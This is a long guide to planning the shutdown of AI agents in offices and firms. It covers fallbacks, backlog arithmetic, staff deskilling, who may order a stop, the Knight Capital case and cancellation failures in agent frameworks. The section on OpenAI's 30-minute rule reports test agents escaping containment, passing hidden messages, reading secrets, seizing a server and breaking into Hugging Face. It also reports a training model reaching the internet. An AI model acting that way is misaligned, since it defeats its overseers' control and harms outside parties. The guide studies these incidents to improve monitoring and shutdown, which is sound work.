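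An agent should have its own account before it goes live, so that the office can disable the account to stop the agent. If the agent shares an account, disabling it also stops every other program on that account. If the agent works under an employee's identity, disabling the account locks out the employee, who may be the person meant to take over.

In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks that teams already running agents don't need a complete inventory to start. He also thinks nobody should run an agent in production if they can't name its owner. Starting with an incomplete inventory is sensible for existing systems, because a company that waits for a perfect list will never reach the later steps. It could start with the agents whose failure would hurt someone soonest. But the office can refuse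 to launch a new system until its inventory entry is complete.

### Set the longest tolerable interruption

For each task, the office asks how long the work can stop before someone suffers serious harm or a legal deadline passes. It asks about each task separately because the same agent handles both emergency payments and reminder letters.

| Task | Cases a day | What a long halt does | Longest tolerable interruption |
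|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments | 50 | Someone can't buy food | 4 hours |
| New claims | 250 | Rent goes unpaid | 5 days |
| Changes of address or income | 500 | People get the wrong amount | 14 days |
| Reminder letters | 200 | Some people miss appointments | 30 days |

The deadline for emergency payments runs from when the work stops, which may be well before anyone notices. If the limit is four hours, and staff need an hour to notice, half an hour to decide to switch to the backup and another hour to log in and find the open cases, they have 90 minutes left to make the payments. A backup that takes half a day to start is too slow for this task, however good it is.

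The limit on how long a system can be off may also depend on the date. A payroll agent can stop for a week just after payday with little harm, but six minutes before the payroll closes it can't stop at all without a replacement. The office should base each limit on the worst day of the month.

### Choose a fallback

| Fallback | Speed | Capacity | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the system | Minutes, if the supplier still offers it | All the work | Known from past use, often a little worse | Low |
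| A second supplier's model | Minutes if the office has tested it, otherwise days or weeks | All the work, unless many other customers switch at the same time | Unknown until the office tests it on its own cases | Moderate: a second contract and regular testing |
| Fixed rules | Minutes | Simple cases only | Consistent, but poor on unusual cases | Low, though someone must keep the rules current |
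| People | Hours, or weeks if they need training | Usually a fraction of the work | Best on unusual cases, if they are in practice | High |
| Declining the work | Immediate | Unlimited | Nobody gets a result | Low for the office, sometimes high for the public |

The right backup depends on why the system might stop. An earlier version is ideal after a bad update, but it won't help the office if the supplier shuts down. It also won't help if the fault lies in the data, because the old version will read the same wrong records. Fixed rules could update the address of someone who has already proved their identity, but they can't judge whether a self-employed claimant's income has really fallen.

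For some tasks, the right backup plan is to decline the work. If a private firm promptly tells customers that it can't serve them, they can go elsewhere, which is better for them than waiting three weeks in a queue. A benefits office is often the only place people can go, so it can stop sending letters but still has to handle claims.

A second supplier's model can take over all the work at once, but it may fail together with the first. Both models may run in the same cloud company's data centres, so one outage would stop both. They may also reach the case files through the same account, so if the security team disables that account to stop one model, the other loses access too. The second model may also work badly with the first one's prompts, the written instructions a model works from. Staff may have spent months adjusting the prompts to suit the first model, and the second may follow them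 but write dates in a format the payment system rejects, or refer half the cases to a person.

If the main model and its backup are each unavailable 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. That rises to about 44 hours a year if half of the main model's outages have a cause that also stops the backup.

Gartner's *First Take*, a note by the advisory firm for heads of enterprise architecture, warns that a system wired directly to one supplier's interface stops working when the supplier's service does. It describes a layer of software between the system and its suppliers that can swap one model for another, or fall back to an open-source model on the company's own servers. This helps, but both models depend on that layer, so the office also needs a way to reach the second model without it. Running a model on its own servers frees the office from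 the suppliers' outages, but somebody still has to write and test prompts for that model. Each month the office could run a sample of finished cases through the backup model and compare the results with decisions that staff have checked.

The benefits office will probably combine several fallbacks. People can handle the emergency payments and new claims, fixed rules can process the simplest changes of address, and the letters can wait.

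### Work out the backlog

Suppose that people can clear 300 of the 1,000 cases that arrive each day and that the halt lasts 18 days, about as long as one real suspension of a model. Each day 700 cases go unhandled, so 12,600 pile up. Afterwards the office can clear 1,500 cases a day, but 1,000 new ones arrive, which leaves room for 500 old ones. Clearing the backlog takes 12,600 ÷ 500, or about 25 more days, so the 18-day halt disrupts the office for about 43 days.

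| Cases people clear each day | Backlog after 18 days | Days to clear it at 1,500 a day | Days to clear it at 1,200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 36 | 90 |
| 300 | 12,600 | 25 | 63 |
| 600 | 7,200 | 14 | 36 |

Spare capacity after the restart matters as much as staff during the halt. If staff handle 600 cases a day during the halt and the system handles 1,200 a day afterwards, recovery takes as long as it would with no staff and a system handling 1,500 a day. A system that can only just handle the normal load never clears the backlog. The office should therefore ask the supplier before launch how far the system can exceed the usual volume and what that would cost.

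If staff handle cases in the order they arrive, the longest wait equals the length of the halt multiplied by the share of cases that staff can't handle. Here that is 18 × 0.7, or 12.6 days, for a case that arrives on the sixth day. That is too long for a new claim and far too long for an emergency payment.

The office does much better if staff sort the cases first. If all cases take about the same time, 300 a day is just enough to handle the 50 emergency payments and 250 new claims without delay. But changes of address or income then wait the full 18 days, past their 14-day limit, so the office needs the fixed rules or extra staff for them. If it also decides that the missed letters never need to be sent, the backlog falls to 9,000 cases and the recovery time to 18 days.

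### Provide staff, access and data

At 20 minutes a case, 300 cases take 100 hours, or a day's work for about 14 people. If they have other work, the plan has to say which tasks they will drop. It also has to list them by name, because "the claims team" is not enough if half the team is on holiday in August.

Each of them needs a personal login that can approve payments, and needs to use it now and then, because many systems close unused accounts. Getting access on the morning of the halt could take the whole four hours.

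Staff also need a list of open cases, kept outside the agent, that shows what has arrived, what the agent has finished and what it has half done. If the office copies this list only at night and the agent stops at four in the afternoon, staff must reconstruct most of a day's work from emails and payment records. With hourly copies during an eight-hour day, they would have to reconstruct at most an hour's work, or about 125 cases.

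The written procedure has to match how the work is done now, which may have changed since people last did it. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* warns of companies that find out during an incident that no one on staff knows how the agent's new workflow operates. Whoever changes the agent's instructions should update the staff manual on the same day.

### How people lose the ability to take over

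A backup plan that lists 14 trained people goes out of date as staff leave. If 15% of them leave each year and their replacements have only ever supervised the agent, about nine of the original 14 remain after three years. The list still has 14 names, but the office's capacity without the agent has fallen from 300 cases a day to roughly 180.

Those who stay may also get worse at the work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations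 before and 22.4% of 648 after. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the real weaknesses that critics have found in the study: the before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

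*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, and afterwards their results were not significantly different from their starting level. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

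The two results may be compatible. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so the loss may fade once people work without help for a while. This is only partly reassuring for a fallback, because staff in the first days of a halt are in much the same position as the Polish doctors, and the backlog starts and the four-hour limits apply during those days.

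Managers can easily miss a loss of skill. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* describes accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only when their company discontinued the system that had automated part of their work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of automated knowledge work, found that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge the erosion. Good results with the AI running are also a poor guide to how well people will do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that predictions from people's AI-assisted results overestimated how well they did once the AI was gone. People who had asked for help also did worse afterwards, though this may partly reflect differences between people who ask for help and those who don't.

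Firms have a financial reason to let workers' skills fade. In the theoretical model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), keeping a worker involved lowers output today, because the AI does the task better, and pays off only if the AI fails later. Workers can also take their skills to a competitor, so the firm invests too little in them unless workers care strongly about learning on the job. Staff have nothing to stay ready for if the AI never fails, so the firm may invest most when the AI works well but fails occasionally.

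Singh and colleagues list practices that keep people involved: AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that people must handle unaided before they get access to the AI, and a rule that they commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. In the benefits office, each of the 14 could handle ten cases a week from start to finish. At 20 minutes a case, the group would need about 47 hours a week, a little over one full-time job. Wu and colleagues found larger gains in ability among people who reasoned more for themselves. This supports the idea, but their study used puzzles, which are very different from benefit claims.

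### Rehearse the switch

The office should hold its first rehearsal before the launch, when it is easy because the staff still know the work. Later rehearsals are the only reliable way to find out that nine people are doing the work of 14. A discussion won't reveal this, because everyone will assume the others can still do the work.

For a full rehearsal, the office picks an ordinary working day and tells staff the week but not the day. At nine o'clock a coordinator disables the agent's account. Staff then have to notice that the agent has stopped, find the list of open cases, log in, sort the cases by urgency and work until the end of the day. The coordinator has added 40 invented cases with known answers, including some difficult ones, such as a claimant with two part-time jobs. The agent stays ready to return, and the coordinator ends the exercise if an emergency payment has waited three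 hours, because the other cases belong to real claimants.

The rehearsal should also check that the agent has stopped. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill, in which the organisation confirms that an agent told to stop can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. It says agents that work as a team must be drilled together, so the office should include any separate agent that posts its letters.

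The office should write down the pass criteria beforehand, or it will be tempted to call whatever happened a success.

| What the office checks | Pass |
|---|---|
| The agent has stopped | The payment and mail systems record no action by it, or by any agent it works with, after the stop |
| People start in time | Staff make the first emergency payment within two and a half hours of the stop |
| Capacity | Staff finish at least 300 cases by the end of the day |
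| Quality | Staff decide at least 38 of the 40 invented cases correctly |
| Data | Every case that was open at nine o'clock appears on the staff's list |
| Return | After the restart, no case is missing and nobody gets paid twice |

The figures come from the earlier steps, so another office would have different ones. The quality test is crude, because 40 cases are too few to distinguish a 3% error rate from a 6% one, but it will catch staff who have forgotten the rules.

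A one-day rehearsal can't show whether people could keep going for 18 days. Once a year, the office could run a rehearsal of about a week on a tenth of its cases. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) asked knowledge workers to go without language models for four days and interviewed them afterwards, on the reasoning that people see how much they depend on a tool only when it is gone. The office could similarly ask staff to note each time they want to use the agent. Some of the uses they note will belong on the dependency list.

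If the office fails on speed, it may only need to renew expired logins. If it fails on capacity or quality, it needs to train people, and until it passes, it should take the tasks with the shortest limits away from the agent or assign more backup staff to them. Before the launch, the office can simply keep doing the work by hand until the fallback passes.

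## Deciding who may order a stop and who must approve it

A benefits office that has rehearsed its fallback can halt its agent without much harm, but somebody still has to decide to do it. If staff need approval first, a manager can prevent a halt that is needless or would cut off emergency payments in the busiest week of the year, but a faulty agent will keep making mistakes until the manager responds. If any employee can stop the agent alone, a nervous new one could leave hundreds of claimants waiting because of one odd-looking letter.

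Neither rule suits every stop. Pausing one claim for an hour does little harm, but switching the agent off for a month affects thousands of people. The office can therefore let staff order small, easily reversed stops on their own and require more people to agree to larger ones. Even a small restart needs approval, because it can bring back the original harm.

### Four levels of authority

| Action | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | If nobody answers |
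|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | Anyone on duty | A one-line reason | Immediate; a supervisor looks within an hour | The task stays paused and a person finishes it |
| Halt one system | A named duty officer, or a deputy | An alert or a pattern of errors that nobody can explain | 15 minutes for the officer, then 10 for the deputy | Whoever raised the alarm halts the system |
| Planned shutdown | Operations, legal and safety together | A fallback that passed its rehearsal, a list of deadlines and contracts, a plan for people at risk | Five working days | The head of the office decides |
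| Restart | The duty officer and someone from safety who did not work on the repair | The cause, the repair and a test on recent cases | None, but they review it daily | The system stays off |

The office's plan for emergency payments allows 30 minutes to decide whether to switch to the backup, so the officer and the deputy have a combined 25 minutes. Another organisation would choose different limits.

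As with a personal agent, staff can pause the system, narrow its powers or undo an action instead of halting it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists three more options, which are to escalate to a person, modify the action, or defer it until some condition holds. Tallam has tested only the core of the design, but the list is useful for assigning authority. Anyone on duty could pause, escalate or defer a single case. The duty officer should decide whether to narrow the agent's powers, because that affects every case. A second person should check any attempt to undo a payment, because the reversal can fail too.

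Pauses can also add up to a halt. The agent handles about 125 cases an hour, and an employee who pauses 20 in a row has in effect made the officer's decision. The software could call the officer after the tenth pause in an hour. An employee may be overcautious or the agent may have a fault, and the officer needs to know in either case.

Operations, legal and safety should all approve a planned shutdown, such as retiring the agent or changing supplier, because each team knows about a different kind of harm. An emergency halt should not need their approval. Once it applies, the EU AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system will probably cover agents that decide who gets public benefits, and a deployer could not delay the suspension to wait for the three teams. The teams can meet by the end of the first day to deal with the resulting deadlines and complaints.

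Requiring approval before a complete stop makes sense when the system protects people. A hospital should not let anyone on the ward switch off its sepsis warnings until the senior nurse confirms that staff have taken over the checks. That nurse has to be on the ward, because waiting for an approver at home would delay the stop without making patients safer.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

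Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with an update to the firm's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

The update reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares it had bought or sold, which Power Peg needed in order to stop, and nobody tested the function again. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight.

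On 1 August the missed server received orders with the reused setting and ran Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, leading to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, roughly $10 million for each minute the orders ran.

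Staff could have caught the fault earlier. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But no system enforced the limit, and the monitoring program neither displayed it nor raised an alarm.

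The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and the next orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight lacked written procedures for several of these steps:

- a check by a second technician when someone installed new code on the router
- a test of old, unused code after someone had changed it
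- guidance for staff during a serious incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). This was the first case the SEC had brought under its market access rule.

Staff at Knight had no instruction to disconnect the router, so they looked for the cause while it kept trading. Nobody was waiting for a signature, so the case doesn't show that approval is too slow. The failed repair suggests a rule for the benefits office as well. During an incident, one person should be able to stop a system, but nobody should change a running system without a second person's agreement. Disconnecting the router would have limited the loss even if the team had misunderstood the fault, whereas the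 repair could work only if they had understood it correctly.

### What the trading rules require

The US market access rule was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. It requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look wrong or duplicated. Brokers must also document these controls and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

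Under this rule, nobody has to approve a stop during the emergency, because the firm has already set the limit at which its system blocks trades. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have taken effect almost immediately. The firm had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the router. Knight would have had to refine the limit first, because the account also held positions from other sources and a crude block might have interrupted normal trading.

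As well as addressing the limits, the SEC criticised Knight in its order for having no procedures to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, lists such controls among the lessons for other brokers.

The EU's later, more detailed rules have applied since January 2018. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

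The EU rules leave it to the firm to decide when to use the kill function. The function cancels orders but does not undo completed trades, of which Knight had 4 million, so it is most useful in the first minutes. The firm therefore has to decide in advance who will use it and on what evidence.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the changes the company made afterwards. Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions and page staff when they find something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

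OpenAI had announced the rule eight days earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which gives more detail. The most severe alerts, which indicate a likely breach of a critical security boundary, go to the safety, security and research teams. The activity can continue only if these teams determine "conclusively" that the alert is false. At the time, the monitoring covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covered all use with tools.

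The 30 minutes start when staff get the page. OpenAI separately aims to send alerts within 30 minutes after its monitors find something, so up to an hour could pass between detection and pause. In a case of its own that July, the UK's AI Security Institute took about an hour after detection to stop its evaluations, isolate the machines and contain the activity, according to OpenAI.

The new rule could have changed OpenAI's response to an alert that a security tool raised about the test agents on 27 June. Staff investigated and found that the agents were using a shared software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the alert counted as severe, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

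On 19 July another alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the company's servers. A 30-minute limit would have paused the tests about five hours earlier, before the agents did either.

In August the rule specified what responders should do if they were unsure, but it still depended on someone responding. According to the technical report, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page within a short time. The company's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. In early September it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

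Later that month, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed, and a time limit for deciding on a stop achieves little if the stop doesn't work.

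OpenAI now has a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before it produces an answer, and doesn't get it if someone has stopped the job. An automated monitor can already order a stop too, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains. If Control Room fails, models get no permission and stop. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. These accounts rely on what OpenAI has said about its own systems.

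### What happens when nobody answers

A stop can require someone's approval, or it can go ahead unless someone objects in time. Both rules give the same result whenever a well-informed approver answers promptly. When the approver is asleep, in a meeting or unsure, the system keeps running under the first rule and stops under the second.

Suppose the travel insurer from the earlier example gets 100 serious alerts a year about its claims agent, 10 of which are real, and staff settle 80 in time. If the other 20 have the same mix, two are real and 18 are false. The rule "stop once someone agrees" would leave the agent running through two real faults, while "stop unless someone objects" would halt it 18 times unnecessarily.

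A needless two-hour halt costs the insurer about $2,800, so 18 of them cost about $50,000. If a fault made the agent get 10% of its claims wrong, stopping it would save about $3,600 an hour after subtracting the cost of the halt. The 18 needless halts would be worthwhile only if each of the two faults would otherwise run for at least about seven working hours. The insurer therefore has good reason to stop the agent by default if it works unsupervised through the weekend. The case is weaker on a Tuesday morning, when a supervisor would see the alert before lunch. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so stopping by default would have been worthwhile there even if it caused many needless halts.

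Toyota's car factories have long used a similar default. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops at a fixed point unless the leader has cleared the problem by then. Most pulls don't stop the line, so workers can pull the cord without worrying much about disrupting production.

The effect of the default also depends on what counts as an objection. If the manager who runs the claims department can cancel a stop by saying the department is busy, the insurer will rarely stop anything. OpenAI's rule is stricter because responders can keep the activity running only by showing the alert is false. The insurer could require the objector to write down what caused the alert and how they checked. An objection like "probably fine, will monitor" would then no longer prevent the stop.

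Systems that protect people should usually keep running when nobody answers an alert. An unanswered alert about the hospital's sepsis software should call in more staff instead of switching off the warnings.

### False alarms and fear of blame

Automatic triggers act quickly and don't depend on anyone being awake, but they are sometimes wrong. Suppose the benefits agent handles 1,000 cases a day for about 20 working days a month, a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, and a real fault occurs once a month. Staff would see about 200 false alarms for each real fault, and after dismissing that many, they would probably pay less attention to the next alarm.

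A rule like OpenAI's does not remove this problem, because tired responders may declare an alert false after a glance instead of ignoring it, and the record will show that they answered in time. The office can check for this by planting a few alerts about faults it has created in a test copy, and by having a second person review a sample of the dismissals each month.

In *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, OpenAI explains that its monitor can automatically stop a customer's conversation with a model. A flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The company advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

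The best way to handle false alarms is to match the size of the automatic stop to the strength of the evidence. One flag from an unreliable monitor should pause one case. At 20 minutes each, ten such pauses a day would take the office a little over three hours to review, while ten complete halts a day would make the agent useless. A complete automatic halt should depend on something that is easy to measure and unlikely to have an innocent explanation. The office makes about 50 emergency payments a day, so the payment system could refuse any from the agent beyond 100 a day. If a flood or a factory closure created a real need for more, the duty officer could raise the limit for the day.

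Automatic triggers also give outsiders a way to stop the system. If strange wording in a false claim could halt the whole agent, anyone could shut the office down for an afternoon by submitting one. An attacker can do much less harm if the trigger pauses only the suspicious claim. Triggers also cover only the faults their designers thought of. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

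People, on the other hand, may recognise a fault and still hesitate to act. An employee who stops a healthy system has the mistake logged under their name, while the blame for waiting is shared by everyone who waited. The emails at Knight went to a group of staff, and each recipient of a group message can easily leave it to the others. Each alert should therefore go to one named person first.

A written default makes staff less afraid of being blamed for a halt. Someone who halts the agent after 25 minutes without an answer has followed the procedure, so no manager can fairly ask why they didn't wait. The office should also say in advance that it will treat a reasonable halt as correct use of the scheme, even if the halt turns out to be needless. Staff will soon notice if managers praise caution in general but question every halt. Someone who halts the agent every week for no good reason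 needs training, though, and may be reacting to a badly designed alert.

### Approving a restart

In the hours after a halt, everyone is under pressure to switch the system back on. In the benefits office, the people who must approve the restart can see the backlog growing by 700 cases a day. OpenAI's experience in July is an example of the harm an early restart can do. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised software store offline, and by the next day it had blocked the known ways in. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, and by 11 July they were breaking into Hugging Face.

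OpenAI had fixed the route the agents had used, but the agents looked for another. An internal team had seen them exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand how important this was. Before approving a restart, the office should therefore ask the technicians what they have repaired and also ask every team that works with the agent what it has noticed.

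The company was more careful the second time. It paused the work that could run code or reach the internet, then examined each workload separately before letting it resume, starting with safety research. In its technical report, the company also promises clearer rules on who may approve a return to normal operation. The benefits office could likewise restore the agent's work gradually, starting with reminder letters, then changes of address, and finally emergency payments.

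Approval to restart an agent should be quick when the evidence shows a false alarm. If the duty officer halts the agent at ten and finds by half past that the monitor misread a date, the officer and a colleague from safety should be able to restart it by eleven. Approval still matters, because someone keen to restart may be too ready to believe the alarm was false. But if every restart needs a committee and takes three days, each halt creates three days of backlog, and staff will be much less willing to order one.

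## Shutting the system down without leaving work half done

When somebody orders an agent to stop, its tasks will be at different stages, and each stage needs different treatment. Consider a building-supplies wholesaler whose agent pays suppliers' invoices. At two o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon the agent has 120 open items:

- 50 that it has not touched
- 30 for which it has drafted a payment
- 25 that it has sent to the bank
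- 10 in foreign currencies that it has passed to a second agent, which handles currency payments
- 5 that it has scheduled for nine o'clock the next morning

An employee then notices that the agent has changed a supplier's account number in response to an emailed request. The request came from a fraudster, and some of the money may already be on its way.

### What each way of stopping leaves running

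Most people would cancel the agent's task, end its program or revoke its login. All three can work as designed while payments keep leaving the company. The table assumes that the currency agent has its own login, and that the scheduler, a program that starts jobs at set times, runs separately and keeps a copy of the invoice agent's login.

| Way of stopping | 50 untouched | 30 drafted | 25 at the bank | 10 with the currency agent | 5 scheduled |
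|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | Stop | Stop, except any the agent is already sending | Continue | Continue | Go out tomorrow |
| End the program | Stop, unless the server restarts it | Stop, unless the server restarts it | Continue | Continue | Go out tomorrow |
| Revoke the login | Agent can't pay them | Agent can't send them | Continue | Continue | Fail tomorrow |
| Drain | Staff take them | Agent sends them | Agent waits for the bank | Agent waits for the result | Go out tomorrow |
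| Withdraw authority and add a fence | Stop | Stop | Continue until the bank settles or withdraws them | Stop, except any already paid | Stop |

After cancelling the task or ending the program, 40 payments can still go out. Revoking the login reduces this to 35, but the other 5 fail the next morning, perhaps unnoticed until the suppliers complain. Draining is usually the gentlest method, but it is the worst choice here because it lets up to 70 payments through, including 30 drafts that may contain the fraudster's account number.

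Zhu and Wang explain in their September 2026 paper on withdrawing an agent's authority that a confirmed cancellation proves that a system received the request. Two common standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents pass tasks to each other, treat cancellation as an attempt and don't guarantee that the work has stopped. When a program ends, that proves only that this program has stopped, and it may already have put messages in other systems' queues.

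Revoking a login guarantees only that the system that issued it will no longer accept it. Another system may have checked the login an hour ago and have no reason to check again before it completes the work. The bank in the example is in that position. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, so the company needs the cooperation of whoever is carrying out the request to cancel it.

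### Cancellation and timeouts in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents on a framework, ready-made software that runs the agent and lets them cancel it or set a deadline. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether an agent's action could still take effect after a cancellation or missed deadline. The tests used small programs in which the stop came while a tool was partway through an action, and a log recorded whether the action still happened. The tests involved no AI model, so the results depend only on the frameworks.

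| Framework | After cancellation | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action happened if the tool ran on a separate thread | Action happened |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action happened if the tool ran on a separate thread | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action happened if the tool ran on a separate thread | Action happened |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action happened if the tool ran on a separate thread | No late action; the framework refuses to set a deadline for tools it can't interrupt |
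| CrewAI | Action happened if the tool ran on a separate thread | Action happened, and the framework reported the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Action happened | Action happened |

In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the user had seen confirmation that the task was cancelled. This usually happened because a tool was running on a separate thread, in parallel with the framework, which could not interrupt it. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK stopped tools that were written to be interruptible, but the person cancelling cannot easily tell which kind of tool the agent is using.

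The frameworks differed much more on deadlines, which suggests that late actions are avoidable. The OpenAI framework's refusal is sensible because a developer discovers the problem while building the agent instead of during an incident. In the versions tested, LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in deadline setting for a whole run, so Khan used the one in the programming language.

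More robust software does not solve the problem by itself. Developers often recommend Temporal, a system that records each step of a long task so that it can resume after a crash. In Khan's tests, an action in Temporal also took effect after cancellation if the tool sent Temporal no signals while it worked. When the same tool sent regular signals, it received the cancellation and did nothing further. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so developers can plan for it.

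The tests show that late actions can happen, but not how often they happen in real companies. Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and confirmed two user reports of failed cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when it was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex process ran to the end after it was cancelled or timed out. Many more cases could go unreported, since a user who sees "cancelled" may never check.

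Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action has to pass through. Once someone cancels a run, the program refuses all later actions from it and drops any that were waiting for approval. It blocked every late action in the tests, but a tool that a developer forgets to connect to it can still act. Khan therefore also blocked the tools' network connections to everything except the program, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting.

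### Choosing between a drain and a hard stop

A company should drain an agent when nothing is wrong with the agent's work, for example when the company is changing supplier or saving money. To drain its agent, the wholesaler would pass the 50 untouched invoices to staff, let the agent send its 30 drafts, and wait for the bank and the currency agent to report back. Waiting for the 5 scheduled payments would keep the agent running overnight, so it's simpler to cancel them in the scheduler and have a person send them in the morning.

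A drain also needs a time limit, since one supplier's disputed invoice could otherwise keep the agent running for weeks. The wholesaler could let the drain run until six o'clock, then handle any unfinished work as it would in a hard stop.

The fraud requires a hard stop, because each payment could go to the wrong account. If instead a payment looked odd and nobody knew why, the wholesaler could hold all outgoing payments for half an hour and let the agent keep reading invoices.

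The fallback has to take over before the system stops if even a short gap could hurt someone, as with the hospital transport agent. The dispatcher can take over one ward at a time. The agent should lose the power to book for a ward at the moment the dispatcher starts booking for it, or both may send an ambulance for the same patient. A short gap is not a problem for the wholesaler, because most suppliers can wait a few hours for their money.

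The full procedure has nine steps:

1. Stop new work from arriving.
2. Withdraw the agent's authority.
3. Install fences where its actions take effect.
4. Settle the in-flight actions.
5. Cancel or take back work the agent passed to others.
6. Compensate for wrong actions that went through.
7. Hand the remaining work to the fallback.
8. Verify that nothing can still act under the old authority.
9. Record what happened to every item.

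In a hard stop, the company takes the first three steps within minutes. In a drain, it stops accepting new tasks at once but withdraws the system's authority only when existing tasks have finished or the time limit expires.

### Closing off new actions

The wholesaler first redirects the invoice mailbox to a queue that staff can see, because suppliers' invoices would bounce if it only switched the mailbox off. It also turns off anything that can start the agent, such as an hourly check for new mail.

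At 14:08 a technician withdraws the agent's authority. *Safe AI Evaluation* puts this step later, after using the records to find related work, cancelling that work and disabling schedules. That order is safer when the agent's login is the only way to cancel its work. The wholesaler can avoid the problem by setting up a second login in advance, for a person, that can look up and cancel payments but can't make them. It can then withdraw the agent's authority immediately without losing control of payments already under way.

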